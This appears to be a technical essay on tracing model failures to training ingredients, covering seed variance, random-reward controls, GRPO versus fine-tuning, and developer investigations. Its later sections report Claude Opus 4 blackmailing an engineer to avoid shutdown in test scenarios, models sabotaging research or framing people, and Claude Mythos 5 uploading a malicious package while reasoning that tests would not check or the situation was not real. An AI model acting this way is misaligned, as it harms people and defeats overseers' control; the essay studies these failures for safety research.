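The developer needs to rerun the original recipe because the released model, which was investigated for failing often, may have come from an unlucky run. If so, an average rerun would fail less often even with nothing changed.

In GRPO, a constant reward gives every response an advantage of zero, so the model should not change unless the training objective has another term, such as a bonus for varied responses. If the failure rate rises under a constant reward, that suggests such a term or a bug. A random reward, decided by a coin toss, still updates the model, but without regard to what the responses contain. Here it raises the failure rate by only 3 points, so most of the 40-point rise depends on what the reward favours.

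An environment is a set of training tasks with its own grader. Leaving one out shortens the training unless the developer replaces its tasks with others, which then get more weight. A failure can also have more than one sufficient cause. If two environments both reward guessing, dropping only one may leave the failure rate near 60%, and the developer would have to drop both in the same run to see that they matter.

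The corrected reward might give 0.3 instead of 0 to a response that declines to answer, which changes only the reward. Adding unanswerable problems and rewarding the model for spotting them would change the prompts too, and the developer could not tell which change had helped.

### Why each arm needs several training runs

The same recipe produces a different model with each random seed. The seed sets the order of the prompts, the initial values of any added weights and, in RL, the responses the model samples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had written down.

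That result came from SFT. *SD-Search* (2026) says RL generally varies more between seeds, but its own standard deviations over five seeds hardly differ, at 0.8 points for two RL methods and 0.7 for an SFT method.

If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ the difference worth detecting, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate the number of runs per arm as

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/δ)²,

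for a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. With their σ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point effect needs about 11 runs per arm and a 3.2-point effect about 40. But three runs are a poor basis for estimating σ. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the 6.3-point effect might need 3 runs per arm or 400.

The developer should estimate σ for the specific failure being studied, because it can differ greatly from σ for accuracy. All three Greek models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, but they left out the requested answer line in 10%, 41% and 3% of responses. A developer who had trained only the last two, and had changed an ingredient between them, would probably have blamed that ingredient for the difference.

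Seed variation also changes how to analyse the results. Suppose a developer trains three models with the original reward and three with a corrected one, then tests each on 1,000 prompts. The failure rates are 24%, 31% and 38% with the original reward, and 18%, 27% and 24% with the corrected one, so the averages are 31% and 23%. Treating the 3,000 results in each arm as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points, and the 8-point difference looks overwhelming, at seven standard errors. Treating each run as one observation gives a standard error of

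√((7.0² + 4.6²)/3) = 4.8 points.

A t-test then gives a p-value of about 0.17, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to 21 points. Testing more prompts would barely narrow the interval, because sampling 1,000 prompts adds only about 1.4 points of noise to each run's rate.

Prompts are the right unit for testing whether one particular RL model fails more often than its starting checkpoint. A claim about the reward covers every model the recipe could have produced, so it should be tested across training runs, each of which supplies only one such model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which studied repeated trainings of the BERT language model, proposes a bootstrap that resamples both the training runs and the test items. With three runs per arm, a bootstrap over runs understates the standard error by about 18%, so the t-test is safer.

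According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a single run is enough to measure a system's speed if the measurement covers repeated batches, but not to establish a 2-point gain from RL or to show that a method is stable.

### GRPO against fine-tuning on correct answers

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) compared RL with training on the same prompts without RL. The task was to apply a chain of instructions to a range of integers, such as keeping the multiples of 7, tripling them and reporting the median. Every arm of the experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

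Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the alternative to GRPO, sampled 192 responses per prompt from the base model and trained the model to imitate the correct ones. GRPO instead sampled from the current model, drawing eight responses to each of eight prompts at each of 300 steps. Both methods used three prompt sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts ("curated"). The RFT settings came from a 27-run search, while the GRPO recipe came largely from earlier work, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain any advantage for GRPO.

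Before training, Chaudhry registered three comparisons and a rule that a difference would count as real only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds and was in the same direction on a set of harder problems. The table gives percentages, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Arm | Runs | Correct, test problems | Correct, harder problems | Unfinished, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
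| Base model | – | 67.3 | 25.0 | 13.0 |
| RFT, easy | 3 | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| RFT, mixed | 3 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 27.3 | 12.2 |
| RFT, curated | 3 | 66.9 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 14.8 |
| RFT, curated, three rounds | 3 | 70.1 ± 0.5 | 28.8 | 15.0 |
| GRPO, easy | 3 | 74.3 ± 3.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 |
| GRPO, mixed | 3 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 30.8 | 47.5 |
| GRPO, curated | 3 | 77.8 ± 1.7 | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| GRPO, mixed, random reward | 1 | 47.7 | 22.0 | 7.5 |
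| GRPO, mixed, format reward | 1 | 63.7 | 27.0 | 10.5 |

In a registered comparison, GRPO beat RFT by 10.9 points on the curated prompts. GRPO sampled more responses there (19,200 against 14,016), but it also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set, where both methods sampled equal numbers. Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results. GRPO still led when every unfinished RFT response counted as right and every unfinished GRPO response as wrong.

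RFT scored 2.7 points lower with curated prompts than with mixed ones, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would give it most of GRPO's advantage. RFT also scored 3.7 points higher with mixed prompts than with easy ones. The same comparison for GRPO showed a 4.4-point difference, which fell short of the threshold because the easy-prompt runs varied too much. The smaller effects are doubtful because testing the same model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

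The experiment does not isolate what makes GRPO better. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, compares responses within a group, uses a different learning rate in some comparisons and keeps sampling from the improving model. To test the effect of this repeated sampling, Chaudhry ran RFT in three rounds, each sampling from the previous round's model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The RFT arm barely improved on the base model, perhaps because easy prompts dominated its training data. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the mixed set came from hard prompts.

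A GRPO run with the same prompts and seed as the two single-run controls reached 78.7%. This was 11.4 points above the base model, which measures the overall effect of the RL run, and 31 points above the random-reward control, which estimates how much the run gained from a reward that tracked correctness.

The conclusion drawn from the format control depends heavily on temperature. This control rewarded any finished response with a clearly stated answer, whether or not the answer was correct. At temperature 0, it scored below the base model. At temperature 1, accuracy was 42.5% for the base model, 60.3% with the format reward and 77.1% for GRPO on mixed prompts, so the format reward produced about half of GRPO's gain.

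Chaudhry's study is about accuracy, but the last column of the table also helps identify the cause of a failure. GRPO on mixed prompts left 47.5% of the harder problems unfinished at the token limit, up from 13% for the base model. RFT on the same prompts left 12.2% unfinished, and the two controls left 7.5% and 10.5%. Neither practice on the problems nor RL updates alone seem to cause the overruns, so the remaining explanation is the combination of RL with a correctness reward. The controls are single runs, but the three GRPO runs ranged from 41.5% to 54.5%, far above both.

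Two extra seeds for each control would have added only about 24 GPU-hours to a project that used 253, including 71 on RFT configurations that Chaudhry did not select.

### What random rewards do

A random-reward control is especially unreliable with one seed. The coin toss favours no response over another, so the updates roughly cancel on average, but they can still change the model a lot in a single run. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B this way eight times on school-style arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four runs reached 59% to 77.5%, so the other four averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy. A single control run could therefore have shown a gain of more than 45 points or almost no gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stretch of training, the average change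 ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

Interest in random rewards began with the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that training with them raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 about three quarters as much as training with correct rewards. Part of that gain came from a baseline score that was reported too low, as described earlier, and the effect was mostly absent in Llama and OLMo 2 models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three explanations and describes the question as open.

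*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which may favour behaviour that is already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and argues that stronger models gain because fewer of their responses are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

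In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested when the effect holds by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several rewards on mathematics and logic. The table shows accuracy in percent on three of their benchmarks: MATH-500, the Operation tasks from the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, and BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks.

| Model and task | Before RL | Correct reward | Random reward | Format reward |
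|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only where the model can already find the right answer within several attempts, as measured by pass@k. They also conclude that contamination is not necessary for these gains, since neither model could complete any truncated Operation prompt but both improved on that task. The evidence that contamination is not the only cause is good, but the pass@k rule is less certain. Random rewards also raised Qwen from 1.5% to 10.2% on a puzzle set where its pass@k was low. On MATH-500, the format reward worked nearly as well as the random one, so much of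 Qwen's gain there may have come from formatting answers properly.

Mao and colleagues show that the effect of training on random rewards depends on the starting checkpoint. They attached random rewards to stored responses and trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical data, 16 times each. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. A developer therefore can't rely on a random-reward result from another model and has to run the control from the same checkpoint as the RL run.

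They also prove that a random reward gives the model no information about which answers are correct, provided that nothing else in the procedure uses the correct answers. Picking the best run by its test score breaks this condition, so the average across runs is the figure to use for a control arm. One of their most striking results, a rise from 13.5% to 80%, was the best of 16 runs whose average gain was 4.5 points.

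Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the control in a later RL run. Their SFT model left out the requested answer line in 24% of responses. RL with a reward for correct behaviour cut the rate to 2.5%, while RL with a random reward left it roughly unchanged, so the improvement depended on what the reward favoured.

### The Hallucination Tax: cause and remedy

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied almost the same failure as the one in the missing-figure example. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 answerable competition problems, then tested whether the models declined unanswerable questions. A response counted as declining only if its boxed final answer was "I don't know."

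Refusals fell in all four models on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% after it. Its failure rate rose from 70% to 92%, so RL amplified a failure that was already present.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by a language model, and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table compares results, in percent, for RL without and with the replacement. UMWP contains mathematical word problems, SelfAware contains factual questions such as "Where are all the aliens?", and SUM is Shi and colleagues' own set of altered competition problems.

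| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, SelfAware | Declined, SUM | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

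The before/after comparison is good evidence that the RL run lowered the refusal rate, because the run was the only difference between the two models, but it does not show which part of the run was responsible. The most plausible cause is that every training problem had an answer, so declining never earned a reward. But RL might also have made the models less likely to follow the instruction to write "I don't know", and a model that pointed out the missing information in other words would count as failing. Another run with a random reward would help to separate these explanations.

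The 10% arm shows that a remedy works, but that is weak evidence about the cause. If the arm had merely removed the cause, refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on word problems should have stayed near 30%. They rose to 85%, so the new problems taught the model a response it had seldom given before. To test the cause directly, the developer could keep the original problems and leave responses that decline out of the updates, so that RL neither encourages nor discourages them. If refusals then stayed near 30%, the cause would be how RL had treated those responses.

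Shi and colleagues infer from the SelfAware results that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The results cannot support this inference because the test used only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The loss of accuracy is also less clear than they suggest. Accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by 3 to 10 points, but with only one figure per arm, drops of that size could be seed variation. Seed variation is unlikely to explain the rises of 69 to 93 points in refusals in the three larger models.

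### Choosing which ablation to run

A developer with dozens of datasets and environments can't practically retrain without each one, so a shortlist of likely causes helps. Murray and colleagues' February 2026 study of unintended habits, described earlier, introduced two tools that can produce such a list.

SURF finds prompts that trigger a failure. It starts from a written description of the failure, such as "contradicts a user who is right", and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round it combines up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes prompts that fit them. The model under test answers, and another model scores each answer for the failure from 0 to 100. Attributes from high-scoring prompts become more likely to be used in the next round. The search usually converges within 15 rounds of about 360 prompts each.

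Because SURF keeps the worst cases, its results don't show how common a failure is. Tülu 3 wrongly contradicted the user on 85% of SURF's top 75 prompts for that failure. When Murray and colleagues reworded and resampled prompts found this way, failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, so most of the prompts had not triggered failures just by chance.

TURF traces a failure to training data and needs access to all of that data. First, a language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training response. Given a failed response, TURF identifies the attributes that make it a failure, finds the 1,000 training responses with the most similar attributes, and counts the kinds of prompts they answered. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a user wrote formally. Of the 1,000 matching responses, 831 answered prompts with elaborate, formal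 vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset.

The raw count can suggest a cause but doesn't measure influence, because an attribute that is common throughout the data will have a high count for any failure. The developer should compare the count with the attribute's share of all prompts, then retrain to test the suspected cause.

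Murray and colleagues used retraining to study another habit, Tülu 3's rejection of true premises. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that he did not invent it. They traced this to about 250 training examples in which the response correctly rejects a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The examples come from coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back. Retraining with fewer of the 250 examples reduced the false rejections, and so did adding examples in which the response accepts a true premise. Removing the rest of coconot also reduced them, so the habit had at least two sources in the data.

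These ablations covered SFT but not the full RL pipeline, so they don't show how much of the effect would survive RL. TURF also has no fixed set of responses to search when RL is the suspected stage. A developer who saved the responses generated during RL could search them, giving more weight to those with high rewards.

### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Training a smaller model takes less compute, but the results may not hold for larger ones. In Shi and colleagues' study, a run took about 70 GPU-hours for the 1.5B model and 150 for the larger models. Anyone who had tried the 10% remedy only on the 1.5B model would have rejected it, because that model needed 30% unanswerable problems before it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions. Testing only a small model can also make a failure look more consistent than it is in larger ones. Murray and colleagues found the same SFT habits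 in Tülu 3 at 8B, 70B and 405B parameters, but they were most consistent in the 8B model.

Training an adapter instead of all the weights also costs less, but the retrained model may show less damage than the real run caused. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite evidence that LoRA makes a model forget less than full fine-tuning does.

Replaying stored responses avoids generating new ones and gives both arms identical data. But the responses no longer change as the model does, so a failure that grows by reinforcing itself may stay small. When Mao and colleagues trained the OLMo 2 checkpoint from the eight-run experiment on its own stored responses, random rewards raised its accuracy by 13.7 points, about half the gain with fresh responses. Runs vary so much that this difference could be due to chance.

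Replacing RL with fine-tuning on high-reward responses (RFT) is riskier. In Chaudhry's experiment, the model trained with RFT on the mixed prompts left about as many hard problems unfinished as the base model did, so a developer using RFT in place of GRPO would have missed the overruns.

A fork that starts partway through the run still uses the real model and algorithm. In the earlier table of checkpoints, the failure rate rose from 6.5% at step 200 to 16.5% at step 600, so a fork could cover just those 400 steps, or 40% of a full run. It would test whether an ingredient kept the failure rate rising after step 200, but it can miss an ingredient that had its effect before then.

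The original recipe has to produce the failure in whichever substitute the developer chooses before any other arm is worth running. If it doesn't, the developer can't learn anything by removing an ingredient. If it does, and removing an ingredient prevents the failure, the developer can confirm that one result at full scale.

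## Three developer investigations and their verdicts

Outside evaluators cannot run fork experiments on most commercial models, because only the developer has the checkpoints, training data and rewards. They can still check whether a developer's published evidence supports its verdict. In 2026, OpenAI traced an odd habit to a reward. Anthropic attributed one failure mainly to pretraining and looked for the origin of another but found no single cause.

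### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a mostly harmless failure. The company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These metaphors became even more common with GPT-5.4.

Word counts alone don't prove a fault, since some users ask about goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the conversation needs, and recommends comparing its frequency with a matched baseline. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its training data, classifying raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but finding most mentions of frogs legitimate.

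Mentions of "goblin" clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's several optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This counts against the explanation that the models had picked up a trend from the internet, because the word should then have spread fairly evenly through ChatGPT's responses.

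This narrows the search but doesn't separate training from prompting. The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. People who choose such a personality may also talk more about fantasy games. Changes between releases are more informative. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default personality, and fell with Efficient and Professional. If Nerdy's prompt and users stayed much the same, its 40-fold rise must have come mostly from training.

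### The reward comparison

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during RL that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing responses to the same task controls for the task's subject and difficulty. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the smallest audit that could give 76.2%, with 16 of 21 datasets positive, a reward with no preference would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 3% of the time. The evidence is slightly weaker than this suggests because the researchers singled out the reward after seeing the results.

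Even a small preference can matter. Suppose an algorithm like GRPO compares eight responses, where seven score 0.80 and one with a goblin scores 0.82. The goblin response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.90, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In practice the other scores would vary too, which would dilute the effect.

The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To find out, OpenAI could replace "goblin" with a plain word in some of the high-scoring responses and score them again. If the scores stayed the same, the reward would be favouring playfulness in general, and the model might just develop another tic after mentions of creatures were filtered out.

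The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared without it. It tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A fivefold rise, for example, might take the rate from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from training with the Nerdy prompt to the rest of the model's behaviour.

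That is plausible, but a second reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also produce a parallel rise. The release figures suggest much weaker transfer: mentions rose 40-fold under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6-fold under the default. Both findings could be right, since the first tracks changes during training and the second compares real conversations across releases.

A rerun without the Nerdy reward would test the verdict directly. If goblin mentions stopped rising both with and without the prompt, the reward would be responsible for both increases. OpenAI's repairs don't isolate the reward's effect, because the company removed the reward and filtered the training data together. It had also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, but retiring a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins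 mentioned as often as everyone else did, total mentions would fall by about 66% even with the trained habit intact.

The evidence therefore supports the verdict "amplified", and the Nerdy reward is very likely a cause. "Introduced" would be wrong because a percentage rise means earlier models already used the word. OpenAI also accepts that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

### When RL responses become SFT data

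GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy excluded. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing the two words. It describes a feedback loop in which RL rewards a playful style, some rewarded responses mention a creature, and the model produces more responses like those. Developers then use these responses for SFT, which strengthens the habit.

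The loop makes it harder to tell which stage introduced a failure. The table gives invented rates for two models, the second of which was trained with SFT on responses from the first model's RL run.

| Mentions per 10,000 responses | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 |
| After SFT | 1 | 8 |
| After RL | 10 | 12 |

An evaluator with the second model's checkpoints would correctly report that SFT added seven mentions of goblins and RL added four. But the SFT examples contained goblins only because RL had rewarded them in the first model. Filtering the SFT data would help the second model, but if the reward stayed in place, RL would soon produce new goblin examples for a third model's SFT data.

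It is unclear how much of the rise in GPT-5.5 came from each source. Its training started before OpenAI had found the cause, so its own RL may also have included the faulty reward. Measuring mentions at its SFT checkpoint would show how much of the habit predated RL. Repeating SFT on filtered data would show how much of that earlier habit came from the reused responses.

OpenAI also gave GPT-5.5 an instruction in Codex that, according to PC Gamer, forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. An evaluator who tested the model only through Codex might conclude that training had removed the habit. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so users can run the model with or without it.

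### Blackmail in Claude 4

Anthropic's first case is a much more serious failure, although it occurred only in fictional test scenarios. In one, a model working as a company's email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same research, consider three hypotheses:

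- *Faulty behavioural training.* The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- *Capabilities training.* Blackmail was a bad generalisation from other training, such as tasks meant to improve the model's abilities.
- *A gap in safety training.* Safety training did not teach Claude how to act in such scenarios, so it fell back on habits from pretraining, where many stories depict AI systems that behave badly.

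When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. Anthropic's researchers conclude that this gap is "largely responsible" for the failure. The shorter post combines the first two hypotheses into one about misaligned rewards, which hides an important difference in how well the experiments test them.

The best evidence for the gap is a model that blackmailed before it had any RL. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on generic chats, and it blackmailed in more than 60% of runs, so the failure did not require RL on that model. But the chats came from a production RL run, so SFT could have passed on something an earlier model had learned during RL, as with the goblins.

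Ordinary chats are unlikely to contain blackmail, but removing visible misconduct from training data may not be enough to stop a model from learning it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic transcripts of adversarial tool use. The model leaked confidential information more often, and training on a filtered version of the data also produced high rates of leaking. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every model, so the study is weak evidence about blackmail. Testing Anthropic's base model before any SFT would avoid the influence of fine-tuning data, provided the evaluator could get the model to attempt the task.

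Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing the model's behavior before SFT. They continued training the base model on stories about admirable AI systems and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

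This shows that text resembling pretraining data can reduce the failure. It is weaker evidence that pretraining caused it, because stories about kind AI systems might reduce blackmail whatever its origin. The unanswerable problems that taught models to decline questions might also have worked whatever the origin of that failure. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain. Training another copy of the model on the same number of stories without AI characters would at least show whether the subject matters.

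In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 was less likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used a randomly chosen name. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model falls back on pretraining when it is not acting as Claude. But safety training tied to the name "Claude" could also suppress a habit learned in capabilities training, and the habit would then reappear under another name.

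### Testing the gap with better safety data

If safety training had a gap, filling it should reduce misaligned behavior. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested it in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average share of misaligned responses.

| Additional training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned responses (%) |
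|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 | 3 |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 | about 1 |

The results support part of the hypothesis. Better safety data nearly eliminated the failure in these tests, so Claude 4's safety training was clearly inadequate. But a lack of similar scenarios does not seem to have been the only problem, because about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in such scenarios lowered the failure rate by only seven points. Conversations in which Claude only gave advice worked much better, with a tenth as much text. The training seems to have lacked ethical reasoning more than practice with tools. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its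 advice to fit the constitution, the failure rate was 19%.

The rewards may also have been faulty. Selecting training responses with the preference model, which scores responses during RL from human feedback, worked even worse than removing bad behaviour with an ordinary language-model judge. The researchers believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for these scenarios. If so, adding the scenarios to the RL training set would have filled the gap in coverage, but the reward might still not have discouraged blackmail.

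### What harmlessness training can rule out

The main evidence against faulty behavioural training and capabilities training as causes comes from an RL experiment. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four snapshots of a small, Haiku-class model. One had SFT on generic data, mainly mathematics, coding and other benign tasks. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those then had SFT on high-quality safety data. All four then went through RL in environments targeting harmlessness.

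The snapshots that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others, and alignment also improved in the baseline run. Kutasov and colleagues infer from this that neither faulty behavioural training nor capabilities training caused the blackmail. The baseline improved only a little. Anthropic reports in the shorter post that misalignment "only slightly decreased" in a scaled-down run and levelled off early.

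The run is reasonable evidence that harmlessness rewards didn't encourage blackmail, at least in a small model. It didn't include the capabilities environments, so it can't rule them out as a cause. The invented blackmail rates below, in percent, illustrate this.

| RL environments | If capabilities training has no effect | If it encourages blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting snapshot) | 60 | 60 |
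| Harmlessness only | 55 | 55 |
| Capabilities only | 60 | 90 |
| Both | 55 | 80 |

The harmlessness-only results are identical in the two columns, so the developer needs an arm with the capabilities environments to tell the columns apart, and preferably one with both kinds, since harmlessness training might cancel part of the damage. Kutasov and colleagues describe a standard process that uses the same logic. If they suspect an RL environment, they train with and without it.

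They chose the harmlessness environments because those were the most likely to reduce misalignment. That was a sensible way to test whether later safety training would make document training redundant, but RL on capabilities would have been a harder test of whether the benefits of document training last. One successful run also doesn't show that the benefits last in general. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b similar document training and SFT, which made it lie less often on factual questions. After RL based on a constitution, its rate of lying returned close to the original level.

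The existing figures don't rule out that RL made Claude Opus 4 much more likely to blackmail. A model without RL blackmailed in over 60% of runs, and Opus 4 did so in up to 96%. These were different models, so the difference isn't an estimate of RL's effect. Measuring that effect would require testing Opus 4's own starting checkpoint. If it also blackmailed in 60% of runs, the right label would be "amplified".

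Another experiment gives more direct evidence of the gap. Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on a model derived from Claude Sonnet 4's base, using harmful requests in ordinary chats. In some runs, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to part of the environments but left the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the test scenarios improved slightly faster than in the other runs. This suggests that safety training on plain chats carries over imperfectly to settings with tools, although the effect was small and the researchers changed tools and system prompts together.

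The success of later Claude models does not show which original fault mattered most. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. For subsequent models, Anthropic changed the documents, SFT data, RL environments and rewards, so their success cannot be traced to any one change.

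The evidence supports a narrower verdict than the published one. The failure could arise without RL on the model itself, and Claude 4's safety training did not remove it. It is still unknown whether capabilities training made it more frequent.

### Biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

In the last case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during a cybersecurity test. In its written reasoning, the model described the environment as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic asked whether RL had encouraged the habit and whether more alignment training would have reduced it.

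To measure it, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios and ran each five times per model. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with 2.4 for the earlier Mythos Preview and 1.6 to 1.7 for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5, with averages up to 5.9.

Anthropic chose scenarios that elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other production models. If it did not also use Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to choose them, selection alone would make those two models look somewhat better by comparison. The 60 runs also come from only 12 scenarios, so they provide less information than 60 independent tests would.

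A separate classifier searched episodes from RL training, each one attempt at a task, and flagged cases where the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The table compares the two measures for four models. The scores are approximate averages, and the middle score for Mythos 5 comes from a checkpoint midway through RL that Anthropic used for a fork experiment.

| Model | Test score: early → middle → late or final | Flagged training episodes: early → middle → late (%) |
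|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | not given → not given → 2.4 | 4.1 → 3.0 → 2.1 |
| Mythos 5 | not given → 5.2 → 4.1 | 3.4 → 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Opus 5 | 4.4 → 1.9 → 1.7 | 2.7 → 2.5 → 2.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.9 → 1.6 → 1.6 | 2.5 → 2.4 → 2.5 |

Anthropic concludes that RL does not appear to encourage biased reasoning, because neither measure rose during RL. This inference is weak for the training episodes. Midway through RL, Mythos 5 had the lowest flagged rate in the table and the highest test score. Opus 5's test score fell by more than half during RL, while its flagged rate barely moved. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear how the mild cases in training relate to the severe case in the incident.

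The kinds of reasoning also differed. In 42.1% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check what it was doing. It argued that the situation wasn't real, as it had during the incident, in only 0.5%. The second argument could have become several times more common with almost no effect on the total.

### Rewards for "it's only a simulation"

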